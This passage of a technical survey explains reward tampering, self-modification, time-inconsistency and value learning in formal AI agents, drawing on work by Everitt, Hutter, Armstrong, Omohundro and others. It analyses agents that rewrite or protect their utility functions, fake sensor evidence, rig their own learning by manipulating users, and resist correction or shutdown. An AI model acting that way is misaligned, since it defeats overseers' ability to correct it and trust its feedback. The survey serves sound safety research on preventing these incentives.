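The reward function must match the way the model encodes this summary. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that John Smith is healthy as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and after more training it stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would now encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. This is a very small-scale ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees the change may have an incentive to keep its old model and so refuse to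 learn.

A different design removes this incentive. The agent plans as if it will always use its current model, so it has no reason to influence which model it uses later. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the design prevents input tampering only if the reward function gives reward just for beliefs that the agent holds when the task is done. If it also rewards other beliefs, the agent can earn reward by getting itself into those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues think that such a reward function is possible in principle, because an agent that does not tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. But ordinary training can still change how the agent stores its beliefs, and someone would then have to update the reward function to match.

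## Agents that can change their own objective

Hibbard's agent applies its utility function to its model of the world, but the function is software that a capable agent might be able to rewrite. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that sends this command has perfect utility from then on, and only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function.

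### Changing the function or changing its inputs

The chess player that fixes its sensor at 1 gives its unchanged reward function false input, whereas the agent at the text interface gets accurate input and replaces the reward function itself. Real software can allow this. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.

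In this account, tampering means influencing the function by breaking a condition under which the designer expects it to end up matching the intended one. Such conditions include the agent leaving the source code alone and not interfering with the feedback that trains the function. A user who corrects a faulty function as planned changes it, but this does not count as tampering.

Preventing one kind of tampering does not prevent the other. A utility function over the whole history can discount faked reports, but it cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it. An agent that never changes its function may still falsify what the function measures. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase that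 number without playing or altering its utility function.

### Why an agent would keep its utility function

In the same talk, Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its utility function. An agent that loves books would not let an arsonist give it the goal of burning them, because its future self would then work against what it now values. He did not think forbidding self-modification would work, because a system that stood to gain from improving itself would look for ways around any barrier. If it could not edit its own code, it might build a second agent or run a new program on top of the old one.

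The argument fits in one line. Let W(u₁, u₂) be the expected amount of u₁ that results if the agent's later actions maximize u₂. An agent that goes on maximizing u₁ gets as much u₁ as it can, so for every u₂,

W(u₁, u₁) ≥ W(u₁, u₂)

An agent that judges its options by u₁ therefore cannot gain by adopting another function.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) had already built this reasoning into his design for a self-rewriting program. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that, by its current utility function, rewriting now is better than leaving the program as it is. A new function that gave enormous rewards for nothing would fail this test. A single proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of a change includes everything the changed program would go on to do. The drawback is that the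 machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove.

The observation-utility maximizer in *Learning What to Value* needs no proof search, because it scores every possible future with the same fixed U. Hibbard proved more generally that an agent that chooses both an action and its next policy in each cycle cannot do strictly better by switching from its original policy to another. If it could do so after some history, the other policy would have to do strictly better than the original after some next observation. But the original policy by definition chooses the best available combination of action and next policy at that point, so this is impossible.

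One of the proof's three assumptions is that the environment can neither read nor overwrite the agent's program, which excludes the threats in Ring and Orseau's survival scenario. Another is that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better, so it keeps its current policy in a tie.

The remaining assumption is that the agent discounts the future by a constant factor per cycle. Suppose instead that it weights the present cycle at 1, the next at 0.5 and the one after at 0.4. In cycle 2 it will choose between a utility of 1 immediately and 1.5 in cycle 3. In cycle 1 it values these at 0.5 and 0.6, so it would like to wait. When cycle 2 arrives, it values them at 1 and 0.75, so it will not wait. The agent in cycle 1 therefore gains by rewriting its successor to wait, even though it still cares about the same things.

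### Three ways to judge a modification

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues asked what happens when designers ignore self-modification. In their model, each action has two parts, an ordinary action and the utility function that the agent will use from the next cycle on. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting the agent make any modification at any time. An agent that avoids harmful changes under these conditions will also avoid them when it has fewer opportunities.

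The paper defines three agents. Here hₖ is the history after k cycles, uₖ is the utility function in force in cycle k, and γ is the discount factor.

- The *hedonistic* agent maximizes u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …, so whatever function it will have by then scores each future cycle.
- The *ignorant* agent maximizes u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …, and predicts these histories as if its present policy would choose all its later actions.
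- The *realistic* agent maximizes the same sum as the ignorant agent, but predicts each later action from the policy that will actually be in force.

Suppose that each cycle is one game of chess, that the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries, and that a win is worth 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying to win every game is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 6. The agent can also replace its objective with a function that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to prefer one move to another from the next game on, and we assume that it would never win again.

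| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 in every cycle, for a total of 10, which is the highest possible value. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing the function in this way is always optimal for such an agent, whatever its ordinary actions are. Afterwards, the agent might act only to survive and keep receiving its score, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. The paper does not settle which conditions lead to each outcome.

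An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, so modifying itself and leaving itself unchanged look the same to it. The danger is that it will damage itself by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, but an ignorant rover would count only the effect on its route, so it would drive over the rock if that saved a minute. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself typically end up with ignorant agents.

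The realistic agent foresees that it would stop winning if it changed its utility function, and it judges this by the function it has now. It would still have a 60% chance of winning the first game, because the new function takes effect only afterwards, but it would win no later games. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy such an agent adopts will do as well by the original utility function as the original policy would have done. Suppose it adopted a successor policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, that successor would have a strictly lower expected value than the present policy, so choosing it would not have been optimal. The same argument applies to each later successor.

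This improves on Hibbard's result, which shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, since it can break ties in favor of staying as it is. Under the stronger theorem, a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, such as running the same policy on faster code, no matter how it breaks ties. The designer therefore does not have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty might also rule out useful changes.

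The theorem assumes a perfect optimizer that knows what each modification would do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem's conclusion fails for agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the environment or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can then make performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned. For example, if each rewrite cut the agent's performance by 5% without the agent noticing, little more than a third would be left after 20 rewrites.

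Present-day systems are far from the ideal. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional. If a system changes the mechanism that selects its successors, any guarantee that held for the old mechanism needs rechecking. It is not yet known how well goals last when systems based on language models revise these mechanisms repeatedly.

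### Rocks and diamonds

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues moved the problem to a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward in each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is a setting that is either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, but the settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Stepping on either of two special tiles flips a setting. Visiting the tile where the user stands corrects both settings.

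Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. Under the starting settings, the agent does best by gathering the rocks, for a reward of 2 per step. After a visit to the user, it does best by gathering the diamond, for a reward of 1. A plain reward maximizer instead flips the diamond setting and keeps away from the user, so that both settings are +1 and it can gather everything, for a reward of 3.

The remedy is *current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the Gödel machine. At each step, the agent scores all its predicted futures with its current reward settings instead of the ones that will apply later. Flipping the diamond setting no longer helps, because the agent still counts a diamond in the goal area as −1 when planning.

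The settings can still change, and the agent will then pursue something else. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* and distinguish two agents by how they deal with it.

A *TI-considering* agent, like the realistic agent, takes later changes to its objective into account when it plans. It predicts that if it met the user, it would then gather the diamond, which is worth −1 under its present settings. If it avoids the user, it can get 2 under those same settings. So it walks around the user, leaves the special tiles alone and gathers the rocks.

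A *TI-ignoring* agent is designed to plan as if it would always follow its present settings, and therefore makes the same calculation as the ignorant agent. It expects a reward of 2 whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user on its way to the rocks, the settings change, and from then on it gathers the diamond.

| Agent | What it does about the settings | What it gathers | Worth to the designer per step |
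|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward maximizer | Sets both to +1 | Everything | −1 |
| TI-considering | Keeps them as they are | Rocks | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct them | Diamond | 1 |

The good result in the last row depends partly on the map. The TI-ignoring agent does not seek correction. If the user stood a few squares off its route, it would gather the rocks and never learn of the mistake. It would also step on any special tile in its path.

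SARSA and Q-learning are common training methods that may already differ in this respect. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can reflect a later change in behavior. Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA are naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

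### When the reward function affects more than the agent's choices

The 2021 results use three assumptions about the reward function. Under all three, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it, even without the assumption that the function is uninformative.

The function must be *private*, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and shows this to its enemies. Suppose an attack would lower the agent's original utility by 10 and has a 50% chance of happening, for an expected loss of 5. If the new function cuts the chance to 5% and revenge would lower the original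 utility by another 4, the expected loss falls to 0.7. The agent gains by its original function, so W(u₁, u₂) is larger than W(u₁, u₁). Privacy also fails if the function takes up so much memory that the agent would do better to delete the parts it does not expect to use.

The function must be *uninformative*, so that the agent cannot learn about the world by watching how its reward function changes. An agent that could not find the rocks might flip a setting if it expected the user's reaction to reveal where they were. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive, because it plans as if it will never observe its later settings.

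The function must also be *state-based*, meaning it scores the state of the world and not the reward function installed at the time. Omohundro gives the counterexample of an agent whose utility is the total time during which its stored utility function equals zero. Its best plan is to overwrite that function with zero. He did not expect anyone to want such a system, so this assumption is probably the easiest to satisfy. Privacy seems the hardest, because an agent's developers and users can often inspect it and will treat it differently depending on what they find.

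### Protection against correction

The TI-considering agent protects its reward function even when that function is wrong. Its reasoning is sound, because W(u₁, u₁) ≥ W(u₁, u₂) holds for every u₂, whether u₂ comes from an accident, a thief or the designer. The difference between tampering and correction lies in the designer's intentions, which u₁ does not encode. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction as a drawback of the realistic agent. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals, because it would then play less chess.

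Omohundro allows that a system may accept a new goal if refusing would be worse by its current goal. For example, a defeated military system might agree to changes that keep some of its original goals, to avoid destruction. In the grid, suppose that the user will switch the agent off with 90% probability unless it accepts a change. Refusing is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per step. If the user offers to set both values to +1, the agent will gather everything, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1 by its current values, so it accepts. It refuses the full correction, which is worth −1 by those values, even if the alternative is certain shutdown, worth 0. Threats can therefore make such an agent accept a compromise, but they fail when the designer's goal is the opposite of its own.

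The agent also resists other useful changes. If its designers intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, a realistic agent would prefer to stop learning and keep its original function. Designers also sometimes make an agent take random actions so that it does not get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so the agent has a reason to remove them.

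An agent's beliefs remain open to correction even when its utility function is fixed. Hibbard points out that an agent has to look back at its history to find a better model of the world, because if it looked forward, it would have to judge the new model's predictions by the old one. A fixed utility function can't be tested this way, because no observation can count against it.

The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction from its user because it does not defend its objective against anyone. If Omohundro's book-loving agent were TI-ignoring, it would have no reason to stop the arsonist from changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

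*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the agent's goal instead of the way it plans. It takes any goal that places no value on its own survival and constructs a version that leads an agent to accept updates. If the world responds in the same way to agents with either goal, apart from the chance that the goal survives, then the new goal has an optimal policy that acts just as an optimal policy for the old goal would, except that it accepts updates the old one might have refused. This condition fails if a competitor exploits the agent because its owners can change its goal.

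## Agents that learn their utility function from evidence

Dewey's value learner can avoid this resistance to correction. It is uncertain which of several candidate utility functions is right, so a correction from its designers can be evidence about its goal.

### Dewey's rule

Suppose the agent is in cycle k with history h. An observation-utility maximizer scores every complete history h′ with a single function U. A value learner replaces U(h′) with an average over the pool, and takes the action a for which this sum is highest:

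Σ P(h′ | ha) · [ Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′) ]

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over utility functions. P(U | h′) is the probability that U is the right function given everything in h′, so the weights are the ones the agent will have after seeing all its evidence.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's paper, illustrates the point with a drone delivering a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which for a small utility penalty. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.1. Under the drone's present weights, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever it discovers, so checking appears only to lose 0.1. Dewey's rule uses the weights the drone will have after checking, which makes checking worth 0.9.

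The bracket in the formula is a function of the history, written Ū here. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with the fixed utility function Ū, and by Wyeth and Hutter's theorem it has an optimal policy if Ū is continuous. The drawback is that the agent has the usual reasons to preserve Ū, including any bad rule for weighing evidence that its designers built in.

The designer must supply the pool, a prior probability P(U) for each function in it, and the likelihood. Bayes's rule then yields the weights:

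P(U | h′) ∝ P(U) · P(evidence in h′ | U)

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey claims that an agent can learn any initially unknown utility function if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. This condition is demanding because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes the right utility function or the utilities that function assigns, so it cannot learn from experience how likely the evidence is under each possible utility function.

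### Where the likelihood can come from

One source of evidence is human behavior, from which *inverse reinforcement learning* infers what a person wants. In Everitt and Hutter's formalism, the likelihood is the probability that a person with utility function u would take the observed action in that situation. In a version of *apprenticeship learning*, the agent asks what to do, and the likelihood is the probability that a person with utility function u would recommend the action that was recommended.

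These probabilities depend on a theory of how people choose. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), so better actions are more probable but mistakes happen. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose a learner assigns probability 2/3 to ordinary chess and 1/3 to reversed chess, in which the checkmated player wins. It watches a person who can capture a queen or leave it. In ordinary chess, capturing is worth 0.5 and leaving it is worth −0.5, and these values are swapped in reversed chess. With β = 2, an ordinary player captures 88% of the time and a reversed-chess player 12%. After one capture, the learner is 94% sure of ordinary chess. With β = 0, it would learn nothing, since both players would choose at random.

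*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) treats this learning problem as a game for a person and a robot. Both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. This gives the person a reason to act in ways that teach the robot, and the robot a reason to watch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from Boltzmann rationality.

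Neither method stops the agent from tampering with its evidence. If the chess learner shows itself a faked film of a person who leaves the queen alone, a likelihood that assumes a real person made that choice raises the probability of reversed chess from 33% to 79%. Everitt and colleagues note that a Boltzmann likelihood doesn't model tampered data, because such data need not resemble rational choices. Even genuine behavior may fit several utility functions equally well.

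The agent also needs to know how people value outcomes that it has never seen them choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem, and proposes inferring a person's values from their other values as well as from their behavior. Many of our values are instrumental to more basic ones. For example, someone who values exercise for its health benefits would probably also value a new treatment that improves health. According to the paper, work in this area has neglected this approach because the field relies on utility functions, which don't represent how values depend on one another. The proposal would base the likelihood on more information, but the designer would have to get another theory of human psychology right.

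### Whether a coherent agent can steer its own learning

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it might try to learn a goal that is easy to satisfy. Dewey dismisses this worry in a footnote, on the grounds that an agent whose probabilities are coherent cannot purposefully shift them. The reasoning is a standard result called *conservation of expected evidence*. Before the agent acts, its expectation of the probability it will end up giving to U is

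Σ P(h′ | ha) · P(U | h′) = Σ P(U and h′ | ha) = P(U | ha)

If the agent assigns probability 2/3 to ordinary chess, asking the judge may move that probability to 0 or 1, but the agent must expect it to average 2/3.

The result needs two conditions that Dewey's rule does not enforce. First, the probabilities used to predict histories and those used to weigh utility functions must belong to one consistent set of beliefs. The rule uses them in separate places, so a designer could easily specify probabilities that disagree. Second, P(U | ha) must be the same for every action a, so that merely choosing an action neither reveals nor determines which utility function is right.

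Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives an example of what happens when these conditions fail. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can find out for certain which is right by asking its programmer.

It is a mistake for the agent to judge its future actions by its present weights. Suppose it thinks the answers "cake" and "death" are equally likely. If it asks and the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, but causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's rule avoids this by valuing each outcome under the answer that led to it. The cake is then worth 1 and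 the three deaths 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks.

But suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because its weights stay equal until it hears the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to have the answer confirmed.

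This agent's beliefs are incoherent because it is certain what a source it will trust completely is going to say, yet it has not adopted that answer. To exclude such agents, Armstrong proposes a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*, which requires that for every utility function u and action a, the expected probability of u after a equals its present probability.

Armstrong then shows that this is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one item or one of the other, but will not learn which is easy to make until just before it has to choose. If it learns nothing more about its values, it will make three of the easy item, which has a one-half chance of being the right one, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source is about to say that the right item is the hard one. If the agent heard this, it would make one of the hard item and its expected utility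 would fall to 1, so it avoids the source. The expected probability of each utility function stays at one half whatever the agent does, because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard one.

The condition has to hold given any fact. For example, if death is easy to make, the agent must already give "death is right" the probability it would have after listening to the source. An agent meets this condition automatically if it has one consistent set of beliefs about facts and values together and its actions don't affect which values are right. Dewey's footnote is therefore correct about such an agent. Armstrong thought it was unclear how to build one and whether such a strict condition would be useful in practice.

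An agent that fails the condition can get the answer it prefers in many ways. It could ask when people are tired, use leading questions or choose whom to ask. Armstrong mentions the trolley problem, in which people respond differently to diverting a train with a lever and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalizes from people's answers could ask about whichever version gives the generalization it prefers.

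Armstrong's other proposal, *value-change indifference*, drops probabilities over utility functions. The agent maximizes u until it receives a signal to maximize v. Its utility then becomes v plus a pair of constants, chosen so that it neither gains nor loses by the change. Suppose it expects u to be 10 if it keeps maximizing u, and v to be 4 if it switches. After the signal its utility becomes v − 4 + 10, which it also expects to be 10. The constants don't affect its later choices, so from then on it maximizes v.

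The drawback is that the agent plans as if the change would never come. If it can gain 5 units of u now or 6 later, it waits, even when it knows that it will have stopped caring about u by then and will get neither. It would also sacrifice anything it may value after the change for a tiny gain in u now. And it has no reason to preserve the mechanism that delivers the signal, or to include it in other agents it builds.

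### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of agents that learn a reward function while maximizing it. One example is an algorithm that asks a user for a password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password.

A *learning process*, in their sense, is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history. They define two properties that such a rule may have:

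- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.
- A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might learn, is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

A process is *influenceable* if it lacks the first property and *riggable* if it lacks the second. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the argument behind conservation of expected evidence.

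The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function assigns 10 to a banker's career, and the doctor function assigns 1 to a doctor's career. The kind of learning process this is depends on the child's beliefs about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
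|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first row, asking either parent tells the child which of two worlds it lives in. In the last row, the child picks its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle row, the environment alone does not determine the reward function. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the banker function certain, and asking the father makes the doctor function certain.

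### What goes wrong

A riggable learning process can make an agent act against every reward function it might learn. Suppose the last row also had a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Asking the mother would then give 9 under the banker function and 0 under the doctor function, while asking the father would give 10 and 1, so asking the father is better under both. Yet the child asks the mother, because that leads to the banker function and a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a reward of 1.

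Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses plan B if plan A is certain to do better by every candidate function R. For each R, some number g(R) lies below every result of A and above every result of B. In the simplest case, an unriggable process gives each function the same expected weight w(R) under both plans. Plan A is then worth more than the sum of w(R) · g(R) and plan B is worth less, so an agent that maximizes expected value won't choose B.

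They also prove a converse. If a process is riggable, one can relabel its reward functions, swapping each for another in a way that preserves averages, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice. So a riggable process that causes no trouble is safe only because of its particular reward functions.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function pays 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward function without changing which side it will play. The process is unriggable because the function that rewards a white win and the one that rewards a black win each still have a probability of one half. But the agent reverses the reward function, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter 2015 condition rules out this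 process, because if the coin lands heads, reversing the function changes it completely.

A further theorem shows that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, defined over a large enough set of environments, has the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same best policies. The equivalent process may be strange. One version for the middle row of the table gives the world where both parents say "banker" a reward function equal to 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function. The theorem also applies to the reversed chess player, so some uninfluenceable process leads an agent to lose on purpose. Being uninfluenceable guarantees only that facts about the world determine the objective, and the designer still has to choose the right facts.

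Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a small grid. The agent starts between a square with money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, and one with a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent weights the two functions equally. A second agent treats whatever the mother would say as the correct reward function, and the researchers scored both agents by that function.

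| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its score | Score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
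| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the learner already knows what its mother will say but must still make the trip before her answer counts. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both. The learner's choice in the third row is a mistake only if the designer trusts the mother more than the father.

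### A learner that is really a reward maximizer

Everitt and Hutter studied the same problem when the evidence is a reward that the agent can fake. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about the true utility function, which here depends on the state of the world. The agent has one set of beliefs, B, about which states s and observed rewards r will follow an action, and another, C, about how probable each utility function u is. In C, the agent assumes that the reward in state s equals u(s).

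In their example, the agent can end the game in a neutral state or a lost one, and can also fix its sensor at any value. There are two candidate functions:

| Function | Probability | Neutral state | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral state is worth 0 under both utility functions, and losing should be worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3. But if the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the probability of u₂ rises to 1, because under C a reward of 1 in a lost state is impossible if u₁ is right. Losing is worth 1 under u₂, so the agent loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that it was supposed to lose.

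This is no accident of the example. The value of an action to the unconstrained learner is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · [ Σ C(u | s, r) · u(s) ]

After the agent observes r in state s, only functions with u(s) = r keep any probability. Each of them gives the state a utility of r, so their average is r too, whatever their weights. The bracket therefore equals r, and

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

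This is the expected reward, so the learner values every action exactly as a reward maximizer does and will use a delusion box whenever a reward maximizer would.

The two sets of beliefs contradict each other when the agent tampers with its sensor. The chance of a reward of 1 after a loss is 1/3 under C but 1 under B, because B accounts for the altered sensor. The agent uses one to predict its evidence and the other to interpret it, an inconsistency that Dewey's footnote assumes does not occur.

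### Removing the incentive

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid actions that bring B and C into conflict. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, in every state s that might follow it, B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r. The agent chooses the permitted action with the highest value. It may not fix the sensor at 1 and lose, because then B(1 | s) = 1 but C(1 | s) = 1/3.

The proof that this removes the incentive to tamper takes a few lines. Under a permitted action, the expected probability of u after the agent sees its reward is

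Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

= Σ C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

= C(u) · Σ C(r | s, u)

= C(u)

The second line replaces B with C and writes out Bayes's rule. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible rewards add up to 1. Putting this result into the value formula gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent judges an action by the states it leads to and by its current beliefs about which states are good. In the example, losing is worth −1/3 and the neutral state 0, so the agent prefers the neutral state.

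The agent can still learn under this condition, which Everitt and Hutter compare to opening a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

The theorem requires the designer to make B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate. One method is to find a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate and derive C from B there. If the agent expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3 after a loss that the sensor reports accurately, then u₁ must have probability 2/3 and u₂ 1/3. The neutral state wouldn't help, since both functions give it 0. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, which is an advantage over Dewey's fixed U.

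Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 (the lowest reward), or always report 3 (the highest). The agent could go to any state, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The consistency-preserving agent recovered the probabilities of the ten functions from two states with an accurate sensor, then chose among the permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor. The experiment confirms that the calculation works, but the agent knew in advance how every state would affect its sensor.

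The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions, where learning matters most, for later work. An agent that skipped the constraint and directly maximized the last formula, updating C as rewards came in, would judge its future by its present beliefs. It would then have a reason to stop learning, as in the cake example.

The two sets of beliefs must also match in every state that has any chance of occurring, which is a demanding condition. An agent with a very broad prior might give a tiny probability to a broken sensor after every action, and then no action would be permitted. Everitt and Hutter ask whether matching on average would be enough. Someone else could also tamper with the sensor, or the agent could do so by accident.

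The pool of candidate utility functions matters too. If it includes a function that simply returns the sensor's reading, no evidence will ever rule that function out, because it fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor has been tampered with. The agent's safety then depends on the designer giving the function very little prior weight or leaving it out of the pool.

### Direct and counterfactual learning

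Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways of making a learning process uninfluenceable over many steps. In *direct learning*, the agent aims to maximize the reward function that its user intends, and treats whatever the user provides, such as instructions or demonstrations, only as evidence about that function. The agent's actions cannot change what the user intended, so tampering with the feedback cannot improve the agent's score.

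The agent may still want to influence the feedback to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues show that this is its only possible reason to do so if the feedback meets conditions like those for the reward function in their gridworld. The feedback must be private and reveal nothing about how the world works, and the reward must not depend on it.

It is usually good for an agent to want better information about its utility function, but this could lead it to forcibly interrogate its user. Direct learning also relies heavily on the prior and likelihood. The agent ignores feedback that its likelihood treats as uninformative, which protects it against false feedback but is dangerous if the likelihood wrongly treats a sincere, correct correction that way.

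In *counterfactual learning*, the agent pursues the objective that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy chosen by the designer. This does not require the designer to write a likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximizes whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. That agent can write the message itself. If it must instead maximize the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own message gives it no information about that reward. The construction turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The second agent in the grid experiment used it, with a safe policy of walking straight to the mother.

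The agent has to predict what would have happened, so this works only if the user's responses follow stable patterns that the agent can learn and that hold in both the real and the imagined case. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, for example, such patterns let the agent work out that visiting the user would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds without making the visit. The drawback is that the agent may ignore a correction that the safe policy would never have prompted. If a user sees the agent about to crush a neighbor's fence on the way to the diamonds and tells it to value diamonds less, the correction doesn't count, because nobody would have said this had the agent stayed with the user.

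Both methods can take a great deal of computation, so a real system would have to approximate them. *Value learners & wireheading* warns that approximation can bring the old problems back. A person who cares only about the next three years might take out a loan that falls due just after that. A year later, their three-year window includes the repayment, so they start to worry about it. The original plan would go better if the later self didn't worry. Similarly, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead has a reason to sabotage its later selves so that they keep looking only as far as the original end point.

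The post proposes testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. A learner that takes its goal from people's feedback, and predicts how its actions will change that feedback, may well expect to. One fix is to have the agent predict its future goals with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The model is deliberately wrong, but the agent uses it only to decide what to value. Like the safe policy, this fix makes the goal the agent expects to end up with independent of its actions.

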